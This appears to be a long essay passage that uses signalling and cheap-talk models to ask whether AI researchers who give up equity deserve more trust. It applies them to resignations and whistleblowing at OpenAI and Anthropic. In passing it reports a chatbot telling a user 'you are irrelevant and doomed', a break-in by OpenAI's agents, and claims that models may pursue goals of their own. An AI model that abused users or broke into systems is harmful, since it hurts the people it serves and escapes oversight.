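In *Money talks?*, De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) use a simple version of this model that also suits a departing AI researcher. Suppose she knows how dangerous her old company's plans are on a scale from 0 to 10, while outsiders consider every level equally likely. They want the strength of their reaction to match the level of danger. She is more cautious and wants a reaction one point stronger.

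If outsiders took her numbers literally, she would report a danger of 5 as a 6. They would learn to subtract a point, she would add another, and soon her exact numbers would mean nothing. But she can still say "low" or "high". Suppose outsiders take "low" to mean anything from 0 to 3 and "high" to mean anything from 3 to 10, and react as if the danger were in the middle of the range, at 1.5 or 6.5. If the danger is 2, she wants a reaction of 3. That is closer to 1.5 than to 6.5, so she honestly says "low". If the danger is 5, she wants a 6 and honestly says "high". At exactly 3 she wants a 4, which is equally far from both, so 3 is where she switches from "low" to "high".

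If she wanted a reaction more than 2.5 points too strong, she would say "high" whatever the danger, and outsiders would ignore her. Cheap talk is therefore informative only if the speaker and the listener want similar enough things. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a former employee wants what they want, because she may be trying to protect the public or to hurt her old boss.

### When a price carries information

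Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed how a costly act can convince people when words alone can't. In his model, employers cannot tell productive applicants from unproductive ones, and education teaches nothing useful. Put into dollars, some workers in his example are worth $100,000 to an employer and others are worth $50,000. Suppose employers pay the higher wage only to people with a degree, and the degree costs productive workers $37,500 in money and effort but costs the others $75,000, because they find studying harder. Productive workers get the degree because the $50,000 raise is more than it costs them. The others don't, because it would cost them more than they would gain, so employers are right to trust the degree.

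If the degree cost everybody $37,500, everybody would get one and employers would learn nothing from it. If it cost everybody $75,000, nobody would get one. A high price is therefore not enough to make a signal informative. The signal has to cost less for people who have the quality it is supposed to show, which Spence calls his critical assumption.

Giving up equity does not obviously meet this condition. If a company threatens to cancel $1 million in shares, an honest critic and a liar both stand to lose $1 million. But Spence counts psychological burdens as well as money, and an honest critic who signs a promise of silence has to live with hiding a danger. Refusing to sign spares her that burden, so her net loss is smaller than that of someone who invented the charge.

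The employers in Spence's model can also check their beliefs. They hire people, see how well they work, and stop paying extra for degrees if the graduates disappoint them. Outsiders have had few chances to check whether AI researchers who give up equity deserve more trust, because such cases are rare and many of the warnings concern events that may be years away.

A price can be informative even when it is the same for everyone. *Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 2000) adds to Crawford and Sobel's model the option of deliberately destroying money in public. This costs an honest speaker as much as a dishonest one, so it can separate them only if they differ in how much they want the listener to react.

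Suppose the researcher with the 0-to-10 scale loses 1 unit if the reaction misses the level she wants by one point, 4 units if it misses by two, 9 units if it misses by three, and so on. In the version of the model where burned money reveals everything, she has to burn twice the danger level to be believed, which is 4 units for a danger of 2 and 16 units for a danger of 8.

If the danger is really 8, she burns 16 units and gets a reaction of 8, one point below what she wants, for a total loss of 17. If she burned only 4, outsiders would react as if the danger were 2, seven points below what she wants, and her total loss would be 53. If the danger is really 2, she burns 4 units and her total loss is 5. Pretending it was 8 would mean burning 16 units for a reaction five points stronger than she wants, for a total loss of 41. She tells the truth in both cases because a strong reaction is worth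 16 units to her only when the danger is serious.

This depends on her wanting the public to react sensibly. Somebody who wants revenge or fame would like the strongest possible reaction however small the danger, and would give up as much money to raise a false alarm as a true one, so outsiders would learn nothing about the danger from the payment. The argument from forfeited equity is therefore most convincing when outsiders already have some reason to think the person is public-spirited.

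Kartik (2005), in *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, found an error in the main theorem of Austen-Smith and Banks but confirmed that speakers can reveal everything they know by burning money. He also proved that, except in rare borderline cases, burning money cannot make words informative if they would have been useless without it. Outsiders who would have ignored everything a former employee said might still learn something from how much she gave up. But if two such people gave up the same amount and told different stories, outsiders should react to both the same way, because the lost money isn't evidence for the details of either story.

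In 2009 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich applied similar reasoning to beliefs. He argued that because people learn much of what they know from others, who may be lying, they pay special attention to acts that a speaker would have reason to avoid if he did not believe what he was saying. If a villager says that an unfamiliar mushroom is safe and then eats it, the others have good reason to think he means it, because eating it would be reckless if he thought it was poisonous. The condition resembles Spence's, but here the act has to be less burdensome for people who hold the belief than for people who don't, whether or not the belief is true.

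Forfeiting shares may meet Henrich's condition for some warnings. A researcher who thinks AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade should care less about shares that vest over four years than a colleague who expects to retire on them. Ordinary complaints fit the condition less well. Someone who thinks her company withheld computing power it had promised its safety team may also expect its shares to triple, so they would be worth as much to her as to someone who invented the complaint.

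### What people do in the laboratory

De Haan and colleagues tested the model with players who sent each other messages and could also burn money. Players mostly relied on free messages, which carried more information than the theory predicts. When the two sides' interests diverged further, free messages worked less well, and players with high numbers to report began to burn money to support their exaggerated claims. They burned much less than the theory requires for full honesty, but recipients still believed messages more when the sender had burned money.

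Listeners in the experiment therefore reacted to a sacrifice much as the press reacted to Coxon's. The experiment also suggests that talk that involves no sacrifice should not be dismissed altogether, most likely because people dislike lying. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009), Kartik assumes that a lie hurts the speaker more the further it is from the truth. People then exaggerate only a little, and listeners can correct for it. The correction fails near the top of a scale that ends at 10, because everyone with a serious enough message says 10.

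Warnings about AI seem to be in this position. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that, after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed that AI "could kill all humans". He put the chance within ten years at more than 10% unless governments regulated AI more strictly or the companies slowed down together. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put it at 70%. When several well-placed people are already predicting possible extinction, a newcomer can hardly show greater alarm with stronger words. In an extended version of Kartik's model, people at the top of the scale distinguish themselves by burning money, and resigning before a vesting date might serve the same purpose. But of the models that de Haan and colleagues compared, the best fit to their players' behaviour had lying costs and no burned money.

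### One accusation at three prices

The figures from the example of the ten silent witnesses also show how much an accusation should raise the outsider's confidence. The outsider again starts out 50% confident that the accusation is true, and a former employee who can speak freely makes it 50% of the time when it is true and 25% of the time when it is false. If she makes it, the likelihood ratio is 2, so the outsider's confidence should rise to 67%.

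If a threat to her equity stops four out of five true accusations and four out of five false ones, the likelihood ratio is still 2, and the outsider should still be 67% confident once she speaks. Her sacrifice should not change his confidence in the charge, because people with false accusations were equally likely to make the same sacrifice.

The result is different if the threat deters a larger share of people with false charges than of people with true ones. If 10% still speak when the charge is true but only 2% when it is false, the likelihood ratio rises to 5 and the outsider should be 83% confident that the charge is true.

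| | Speaking is free | Cost deters true and false charges equally | Cost deters false charges more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that she speaks if the charge is true | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that she speaks if it is false | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| Likelihood ratio | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Outsider's confidence once she speaks | 67% | 67% | 83% |
| Accusations in 1,000 such cases | 250 true, 125 false | 50 true, 25 false | 50 true, 10 false |

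A cost can also make accusations less credible. If 5% of both groups still spoke despite the cost, the ratio would be 1 and the outsider would learn nothing from an accusation. This could happen if accurate critics tend to be cautious, or to be long-serving employees with more equity to lose, while reckless critics hardly think about money.

Which column applies to AI companies depends mostly on why people make false accusations. Someone who wants fame for the speaking fees will not give up $1 million if she expects to earn $200,000, but she might if she expects to earn $2 million. An angry employee may be willing to give up a lot of money for revenge. An employee who has sincerely misread the evidence expects to be proved right, so the cost may deter her no more than it deters an accurate critic.

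There is little direct evidence on how well the prospect of losing money deters bad claims. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found a lower share of frivolous lawsuits in health care, where people who expose fraud can earn millions, than in other industries. This suggests that fear of losing money is not the main thing preventing bad claims, because if it were, rewards should attract many more of them. But the finding may not apply to resignation posts on X, because courts could dismiss weak lawsuits and no one screens the posts in that way.

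Even when the cost deters false accusations more than true ones, the public loses warnings. An accusation is more trustworthy in the last column of the table than in the first, but 200 of the 250 true ones are never made. The outsider could have reached about the same confidence from two independent accusations that cost nothing, since two ratios of 2 multiply to 4, which gives 80%. If an accusation is true and two former employees know about it, there is a one in four chance that both speak when speaking costs nothing, but only about a one in five chance that even one speaks at the higher cost. The greater credibility of the remaining critics is therefore a weak defense of a company's threats.

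### The price as it looked at the time

Daniel Kokotajlo expected to lose about $1.7 million when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. OpenAI later changed its policy, and he very probably kept the money, but his refusal is no weaker as evidence of sincerity than it seemed in May 2024. An opportunist who expected the same loss would have signed. Outsiders can learn from a refusal because the expected loss deters some people from refusing, and it can deter them only before they decide. In Spence's model, too, people choose by comparing the costs and rewards they see at the time.

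Suppose a man refuses to hand his wallet to a robber whose gun turns out to be a toy. If he thought the gun was real, he was as brave as if it had been, but if he had already noticed the plastic trigger, he was not brave at all, even though the outcome is the same.

Outsiders need to know how likely a person thought the loss was. If Kokotajlo thought he had a 90% chance of losing the $1.7 million in equity, his expected loss was about $1.5 million. If a lawyer had persuaded him that the chance was only 10%, it would have been $170,000, and many more people would have been willing to accept it. People can later exaggerate how likely they thought the loss was, because a larger sacrifice makes a better story. There is little reason to suspect Kokotajlo of this because, while OpenAI's old terms were still in force, he wrote of the equity as already given up.

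His refusal also made later ones less risky. Once OpenAI had publicly promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity, the next person who declined to sign had much less to fear, so outsiders should treat her refusal as weaker evidence that she is credible.

Unlike Kokotajlo, Ivan Vendrov never thought about what he would lose, so the loss can't be evidence of how strongly he felt, however large it later became.

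Coxon's decision is harder to judge than Kokotajlo's, which put most of his family's wealth at risk. According to Free Press Journal, Coxon said that the financial cost barely factored into his decision, given the scale of his concerns. This remark fits two explanations. He may have been so alarmed that the shares seemed unimportant. In that case, giving them up was easy for him because he believed his own warning, as Henrich's condition requires, and would have been much harder for someone who was pretending. But he also still had equity in OpenAI, so the Anthropic shares may have seemed unimportant because he was already well off. In that case, a less worried person with the same savings could have left just as easily.

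### Critics who keep their shares

A former employee who keeps her equity makes money if the company succeeds, so outsiders should be more sceptical when she praises it. Suppose that people without shares would publicly praise a company's safety work 60% of the time if it was good and 20% of the time if it was bad. An outsider who starts out 50% confident that the work is good should become 75% confident after hearing such praise. People with shares might praise it 80% of the time if it was good and 60% of the time if it was bad, so their praise should raise his confidence only to about 57%. They may still be sincere, since people easily think well of something they profit from.

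An employee who holds equity in a company speaks against her own interest when she criticises it, which makes her criticism more credible. Todor Markov did this when he supported a lawsuit that could have reduced the value of his OpenAI equity. Coxon's OpenAI shares also make his criticism of OpenAI somewhat more credible. The shares could also have given him a reason to damage Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, but he accused both companies of the same thing.

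A critic loses little if her only risk is a fall in the share price. If she owns $2 million of equity and her article lowers the company's value by a tenth of a percent, which would be a lot for one article, she loses $2,000. A critic who can sell her shares freely therefore sacrifices much less than one who must be invited to a tender offer to sell hers, even if their holdings are worth the same.

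Whether a warning goes against a shareholder's financial interest also depends on what it says. Saying that the company neglects safety is plainly bad for its business, but saying that AI could kill all humans may not be, because investors could take it to mean that the technology is enormously powerful. If Hubinger holds Anthropic shares, as a senior employee presumably would, his warning is not clearly against his financial interest. Coxon's warning is easier to take at face value in this respect, because he had no Anthropic shares that could gain from it.

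For the same reason, people should take seriously his remark that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety. He had no shares to protect, and an example of one such compromise would have strengthened his case. The main reason for caution is that he had worked there for only four months and may have missed a lot.

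## The view that it shows conviction and not accuracy

A former employee who gives up $1 million to accuse her company probably believes what she says, but she may still be wrong. In 1844 some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops in the fields because they expected Christ to return that October. A farmer's willingness to lose his harvest was good evidence that he believed the prediction, but it did not make the prediction more likely to be true.

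On this view, outsiders make a similar mistake when they treat forfeited equity as evidence that an AI company is dangerous. The disputed claims of former staff are mostly about questions that an honest person can easily get wrong, such as whether a company takes safety seriously enough or how soon its models will become uncontrollable. If few of the false claims are lies, showing that a former employee isn't lying does little to show that their claim is true.

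Suppose an outsider thinks an accusation is 50% likely to be true, then learns that the accuser gave up her equity to make it. Suppose also that 10% of people whose accusations are true would give up their equity. One in five people whose accusations are false is lying and would never do so. The rest are sincerely mistaken, and because they are as convinced as the people who are right, 10% of them would do so too. That comes to 8% of everyone whose accusation is false. The likelihood ratio is 10 divided by 8, or 1.25, so the outsider's confidence should rise only to 56%.

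The result changes a great deal with the share of false accusations that are lies.

| Share of false accusations that are lies | Share of false accusers who would pay | Likelihood ratio | Outsider's confidence after learning of the sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 1.25 | 56% |
| 50% | 5% | 2 | 67% |
| 90% | 1% | 10 | 91% |

One objection is that mistaken accusers are slightly less likely to pay than correct ones. A researcher about to risk most of her family's savings has a strong reason to recheck her evidence, and some people will find their error in time. If half of the mistaken accusers in the first row dropped out this way, only 4% of false accusers would pay and the outsider's confidence should rise to 71%. But rechecking helps only when the claim rests on evidence she can check, such as an old email, and not when it is a prediction about what AI will be like in 2030.

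An employee who has given up a fortune may be less willing to admit a mistake, because she would also have to admit that she gave it up for nothing. But Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic before his shares vested, told an audience at Stanford University two months later that he was not sure he had been right to leave and might even go back to an AI company, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. His doubts were about whether he could do more good from inside, not about the danger.

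### When the belief lowers the price

People who expect AI to transform the world soon may also care less about money. Suppose a researcher forfeits $2 million in equity and thinks there is an even chance that money will be worthless before she can spend it. To her, the equity is worth about $1 million. A colleague who forfeits the same amount but expects money to keep its value gives up the full $2 million. Comparing critics by the dollars they lost therefore overstates the sacrifice of those with the most extreme forecasts.

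In a 2024 online discussion of OpenAI's exit agreements, one reader wished people realised how useless money would be after the "singularity", the point at which AI changes everything. The reader argued that either we die or we get a utopia in which earlier wealth probably doesn't matter. Another participant, who still expected to care about his wealth, offered a bet in which he would give one share of a stock-market fund now in return for three after the world economy had grown tenfold, unless everyone was dead. Anyone who really expects money to be useless by then should accept, since they would get a share they can spend today and repay it with shares they consider worthless.

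Others replied that money can make a good outcome more likely, for instance by funding AI safety work now. A worried researcher might value $2 million more than an unworried colleague would, because she thinks it could help prevent a disaster he does not expect. Equity in AI companies could fund a lot of such work. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Anthropic's seven founders have said they will give away 80% of theirs, or about $112 billion at the listing price. An employee who wanted to fund safety research therefore had a good reason to stay until her shares vested.

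Someone who expects AI to make everybody rich by 2030 also has little use for shares, so giving them up may show that a researcher expects enormous changes but not that she expects a catastrophe.

Coxon, at least, behaved as if money still had value. When the political scientist Rob Reich asked him at Stanford whether keeping his OpenAI shares hurt his credibility, Coxon answered, "I like money, bro." He agreed that it was "blood money" and said he would donate it if he thought that would change anything. His remark about liking money made him look worse, but it suggests that he felt the loss of his Anthropic shares. A few days later, after people had ridiculed him on social media, he pledged the full value of the OpenAI shares to AI safety organisations, which he did not name, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). He may have made the pledge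 partly to save his reputation.

### What a critic may gain

Outsiders weighing a critic's sacrifice should subtract whatever she gets in return. Savings from an earlier employer also make the loss easier to bear, though they are not a reward for speaking. Coxon has not disclosed the size of his OpenAI stake, which could be worth a lot of money if the company lists in 2027 as planned.

He also gained a huge audience. The speaker of the New York City Council asked him to testify at a hearing on AI in October, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon*. Coxon could hardly have counted on this attention, though someone who craves it might gladly give up a few months' shares for it. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the more than 100 million views he drew with the roughly 1 million that Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic's safeguards team drew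 in its first 48 hours that February. Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. Coxon said afterwards that the response had very much surprised him.

The size of the audience is no evidence that he was right either. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's work on "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more plausible simply because they keep hearing it. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones.

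A critic may also hope for a new job. Coxon plans to work for a non-profit organisation, and a public resignation is a good way to become known to employers who share his fears. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents, and that Coefficient Giving's next wave of funding depends on two AI companies' stock-market listings. The donors most likely to reward a critic of AI companies may therefore get richer when those companies succeed.

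Bass (2026) uses ties of this kind to make a much larger accusation. In a post on X, he claims that "AI Doom" is part of Anthropic's business model and that organisations whose donors own Anthropic stock spread it, and he presents Coxon as a product of this network. Such ties are a fair reason to ask whether those organisations can judge Anthropic independently. But Bass offers no evidence that anyone paid Coxon, and his theory does not easily explain why Coxon gave up his own Anthropic shares. On Anthropic's first day of trading, Coxon stood among protesters outside its headquarters and said the company should refuse to let AI systems build their own successors.

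A rival company can offer a critic a salary and shares. Todor Markov was working for Anthropic when he accused OpenAI's leaders of dishonesty, though he still had much of his savings in OpenAI. Coxon attacked both of his former employers and left the industry, so he had no such reward to expect.

The same questions apply to people who defend the companies. An employee who stays at Anthropic and praises its safety work keeps her salary, her unvested shares and the goodwill of her colleagues. Most of Coxon's former colleagues had just become multimillionaires when the company listed, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026). They may sincerely believe that staying is the best way to make AI safe, but they have not had to give up anything to say so.

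Defenders can point to sacrifices too. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes how Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a critic by listing the company's costly decisions. It had delayed its Mythos model, supported export controls, refused to sell to companies based in China and put 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions cost Anthropic a lot. Amodei conceded that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Export controls, for example, also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The list is decent evidence that Amodei cares about safety, but neither it nor Coxon's lost shares can show whether Anthropic's approach will work.

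Promises to donate shares do not make either side financially neutral. If Coxon keeps his promise, AI safety groups will receive more money the better OpenAI does, just as the charities that Anthropic's founders choose will receive more if Anthropic's share price rises.

### Reports, judgements and forecasts

How much an outsider can learn from a critic's sincerity depends on what she says. For example, a researcher who has given up her shares might report that her team asked for 1,000 chips and got 200, say that her old company's managers are careless about safety, and predict that the company will lose control of a model within two years.

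If she made the request herself, she can hardly be mistaken about the chips, so a false report would almost have to be a lie. Her sacrifice is then strong evidence that the report is true, as in the bottom row of the table. Her sacrifice is weaker evidence if she only heard about the chips from a colleague. Daniel Kokotajlo's willingness to lose $1.7 million made it more likely that he really had heard that Microsoft tested a model in India without the required approval, but it could not show that the people who told him were right.

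Her judgement that the managers are careless could be wrong even if she is honest. She may have worked with the two most careless managers out of thirty, or she may have stricter standards than most people. An outsider should ask how much of the company she saw and what she would have accepted as careful.

Nobody has first-hand knowledge of the future, so her forecast depends mainly on her reasoning. Inside knowledge helps somewhat, because she may have worked with models that the public has not seen. But most people who make false forecasts believe them, so this statement belongs near the top row of the table. An outsider can also examine her reasoning without knowing about her shares.

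The same caution applies to forecasts by people who stay, such as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance of human extinction at more than 10%. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that this was a personal estimate, and that such probabilities are not measurements when nothing like the event has happened before. Other serious researchers put the figure far lower, some close to zero.

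### What Coxon's statements assert

In his most famous sentence, Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. He was reporting what his colleagues think, not making a forecast. In the Turkish version of the thread printed in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he adds that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully for the press and admit their fears in private. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that he also told WIRED that colleagues had described the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity".

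Coxon was in a good position to hear such remarks, and a false report would have meant making them up, so his sacrifice supports these reports fairly well. But they show only that people who build AI are afraid of it, and those people talk to each other and may share the same mistakes. According to Mint, Coxon met Kokotajlo before quitting, and Kokotajlo told him that leaving was the right decision.

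Other parts of the thread are judgements about the two companies. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the risks. He thought people at Anthropic understood them well but were racing to get there first because they did not trust anyone else to act responsibly. He had spent most of three years at OpenAI and only four months at Anthropic, so his opinion of OpenAI's culture rests on more experience. At both companies he worked on pre-training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and not on safety. At Stanford he also said that the companies' talk of slowing down is only "lip service", meant to keep their staff from leaving. Someone in his job would mostly have had to guess at executives' motives.

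The thread also contains forecasts. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes his prediction that AI will soon produce "superhuman systems that can hack anything". In November he said that highly dangerous systems could exist by the end of 2027 if AI compressed decades of research into months and nobody understood the results. He would have learned a lot about how fast models improve from his work on pre-training, but much less about whether other researchers can learn to control them or whether governments will step in.

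Coxon wrote in his thread, "Neither company is acting responsibly," but a day later he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors. The two statements are consistent if he thinks that racing towards superintelligence is irresponsible however carefully a company does it. The Next Web understands him this way, explaining that he called the safety work inadequate for the pressure the companies are under, rather than fake, and that he did not think private companies should make such decisions alone.

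His accusation against Anthropic therefore depends heavily on his forecast. If superintelligence is fifty years away, or much easier to control than he thinks, most of the accusation fails, and nothing he saw at the company would support it. Some readers thought he had seen Anthropic cut corners, but he had said he had no evidence of that.

In October, around the time of his testimony in New York, Coxon called the companies extremely reckless, according to News.at's *KI-Experte wiederholt Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (2026). He argued that nobody knows how to stop models from developing goals of their own, and that no safeguards exist to keep them from acting on such goals. Outsiders can test many of these claims against published research, whether or not the person making them gave up any shares.

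### When sincerity is the point in dispute

Sincerity matters much more when the rival explanation is marketing. Many people who dismiss warnings about AI think the researchers are advertising a powerful product, not that they are honestly mistaken. Coxon expected this reaction and wrote in his thread, "This is not a marketing stunt."

A sceptic who thinks that 90% of false warnings are marketing should take a costly resignation seriously. If he started out thinking the warning was 50% likely to be true, he should now think it 91% likely (the bottom row of the table), because hardly any marketer would pay that price. Someone who already believed that AI researchers mean what they say should barely change her mind (the top row). The two can reasonably react very differently to the same news about Coxon.

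Forfeiting equity is weaker evidence against malice, since people sometimes give up a lot to hurt a former employer. Coxon's remark that he had seen no compromise on safety at Anthropic is better evidence than his lost shares, because a man who wanted revenge would probably have kept that to himself.

Each further resignation should also persuade the sceptic less. Once he accepts that the researchers are sincere, another forfeited equity grant gives him little reason to think their forecasts are right.

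## Whether costly claims have proved more accurate

If the threat of losing money mainly deters people with weak claims, the average claim should get weaker when people risk less money by speaking. Researchers can check this where the cost of complaining changes and an inspector or a court then examines the complaints. There is no such test yet at AI companies, so the larger samples come from other American employers.

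### When complaining became cheaper

Dismissal is one of the most damaging forms of retaliation, and generous unemployment benefits reduce the damage. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, used large increases in these benefits to study what happens when employees have less to fear. The benefits are worth as much to a worker who is wrong about a hazard as to one who is right, so the increases reduced the financial risk of complaining for both.

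After benefits rose, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator, which also recorded more violations and imposed more penalties. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found these effects mainly at firms where retaliation was more likely, judging by their weak employee relations, internal controls and monitoring. This is what one would expect if fear had been keeping employees from making accurate complaints.

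The additional complaints may still have been less accurate than the earlier ones. Suppose 100 complaints a year used to uncover 40 violations, and 120 complaints uncover 44 after benefits rise. Only four of the 20 additional complaints were right, or one in five, compared with two in five before. Complaints and violations found both rise, even though the share of all complaints that are right falls from 40% to about 37%.

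Violations are also an imperfect measure of whether a complaint was right. An inspector who visits a factory about a blocked fire exit may find the exit clear and fine the owner for a faulty ladder. Regulators may also treat some complaints differently from others. *How Racial Disparities Affect the Processing of Whistleblower Complaints* (2025) examines whether the American workplace safety agency's response depends on the racial composition of the workplace. More than half of the agency's inspections start with an employee's report. If the agency takes some workplaces less seriously, accurate complaints from those workplaces will look inaccurate in the data.

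Rewards go further than benefits because they can leave a successful whistleblower richer than if she had kept quiet. Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) studied lawsuits under the False Claims Act, the American law that rewards people who expose fraud against the government. Only 30% of the cases ended in a settlement, and the whistleblower had told the company before going to the regulator in only half of the cases. The researchers acknowledged that both figures raise the concern that cash attracts many meritless allegations.

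They also found that whistleblowers were less likely to report internally at companies with weaker governance, and that those companies were less likely to investigate a report and more likely to retaliate. This is a more innocent explanation for the second figure, since employees who skipped the internal channel often had good reason to.

The settlement rate is harder to interpret. Some lawsuits fail because the accusation is false, and others because the accuser cannot prove a true one. The rate also doesn't show how claims would have fared without a reward. Suppose people would file ten lawsuits without rewards, six of them sound, and 100 with rewards, 30 of them sound. With rewards, each lawsuit is half as likely to be sound, but the government learns of five times as many frauds. That is a good result if a court can sort the sound lawsuits from the rest, but a worse one for a newspaper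 reader, who has to judge each accusation alone.

These results fit fairly well with the lower share of frivolous lawsuits that Dyck and colleagues found in health care, where rewards are common. Neither study shows that claims are as accurate when people risk little by making them as when they risk a lot, but both make it hard to argue that a high personal risk keeps claims honest.

A more direct test would compare what each whistleblower lost with whether her claims were accurate. *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, provides some of the necessary data. It uses lawsuits, a professional networking site and background checks to trace the careers, finances and social lives of up to 1,168 people who had sued under the False Claims Act. A researcher would also need to know what people expected to lose when they decided to sue.

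### The Bing tests in India

AI company staff have made far fewer claims, and no inspector examines them. They have to be checked one at a time, and some combine several claims that need separate answers.

In June 2024, for example, Daniel Kokotajlo said colleagues had told him that Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 on Bing in India in 2022 without approval from its joint safety board with OpenAI. According to the New York Times article, which the NZ Herald reprinted, he added that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

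Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, and that a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it.

Part of the story had been public for more than a year. On 23 November 2022 a user in India wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had replied, "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the exchange was authentic, but noted that it resembled what testers of the new Bing encountered three months later. Microsoft then confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new chatbot. Semafor criticised the company for not revealing earlier that it had tested its chatbot in India.

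Anyone who found the forum post in 2024 could have established that a strange Microsoft chatbot was talking to people in India in late 2022. The person who posted it gave up no equity and was not accusing anyone of skipping a safety review. But the post could not show which model the chatbot used, the point Microsoft disputed.

In 2026 Microsoft reversed its denial and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, an article in the Indian news outlet Madhyamam. The article does not quote Microsoft's words, so it should be read with some caution, but a company has little reason to admit something it has flatly denied unless it is true. Shaw may not have known the facts in 2024, in which case his denial was a mistake rather than a lie. Either way, Microsoft's specific denial turned out to be less reliable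 than a rumour among OpenAI's staff.

The admission does not show whether the safety board approved the tests. In a 2023 statement about its safety practices, Microsoft wrote that it and OpenAI had set up the board's processes in 2021 and used them to review several models, including GPT-4. So there was a procedure to follow when the tests took place. But Microsoft could have reviewed GPT-4 properly before its public release and still skipped the review before the tests in India.

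Sworn testimony has since given some support to the broader worry that OpenAI did not always respect its own reviews. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports on a video deposition that Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer, gave for Elon Musk's lawsuit. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth.

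Murati now runs a rival company, but she risked a perjury charge if she lied, and she was describing a conversation she had taken part in. That makes her a better witness than Kokotajlo on whether OpenAI's leaders tried to bypass a review, though her account doesn't show what happened in India.

Casey Newton of Platformer was reasonable to be cautious about the Bing claim in June 2024, since readers had to weigh a second-hand story against a categorical denial. Someone who believed Kokotajlo because of his sacrifice would have been right about the model, but partly by luck, because he could have been just as sincere if his colleagues had guessed wrong.

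### The threat to vested equity

Kokotajlo's claim that departing employees could lose their vested equity was much easier to settle. OpenAI answered that it had never taken anyone's equity, but this did not rule out that it had threatened to. Within days, Vox published the signed exit documents.

After that, nobody had to decide whether to trust Kokotajlo, because the papers would have been equally convincing if an employee with no equity had leaked them.

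Kokotajlo was right that his equity was under threat, but he very probably kept it. His prediction that he would lose it is the closest to a failed claim among his statements about OpenAI's conduct. The prediction was reasonable given the evidence he had, and it failed partly because he and others spoke out.

### The safety team's computing power

The evidence for Jan Leike's complaint about computing power comes more from witnesses than from documents. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. He may have risked his vested equity by posting this, because OpenAI's old exit terms were still in force, but unlike Kokotajlo, he has not become known for making a sacrifice.

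Fortune (2024) found five people familiar with the team's work who supported his account. They said the problems had worsened after November 2023, when OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman and failed. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Leike, had voted for the removal. One source said the shortage had kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

Fortune also reported that OpenAI had never fulfilled its promise to give the team 20% of its computing power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the team, said the same. This charge is more serious than Leike's, because most research teams want more chips but few have been publicly promised a specific share.

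According to Holmes in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, OpenAI said after the resignations that it had moved the team's researchers into its wider research division to avoid cutting them off from their colleagues. Holmes saw some merit in this but granted that critics had good reason to doubt that safety would get enough priority. The move does not show how many chips the team had received in the previous ten months.

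The accounts of the five sources, Leike and Aschenbrenner make it likely that the team was short of computing power and that OpenAI broke its promise. They can't be counted as seven independent accounts, because the sources may all have heard the same complaints from the same few colleagues, and Aschenbrenner may have been one of the five. OpenAI's records of who used its chips would be better evidence than more interviews, and the company could release them if they contradicted these accounts.

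### What people at the companies believe

Jacob Coxon claimed in September 2026 that the people building AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity, and that many admit this only in private. His claim is about other people's beliefs, so the obvious way to check it is to ask them.

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He replied on X the next day that "Jacob is correct here" and that he and his colleagues really did believe AI could kill all humans. According to The Next Web, he also wrote that Anthropic was doing its best but did not yet have a plan "to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on the way to finding one.

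Hubinger still had his job, and his reply is better evidence for Coxon's claim than Coxon's lost shares are. Hubinger could hardly be mistaken about his own beliefs, whereas Coxon could have misread his colleagues or remembered the gloomiest conversations best. A company also gains nothing when a senior employee admits that it does not know how to make its future product safe, although one could suspect Hubinger of advertising a powerful product when he says that AI could kill everyone.

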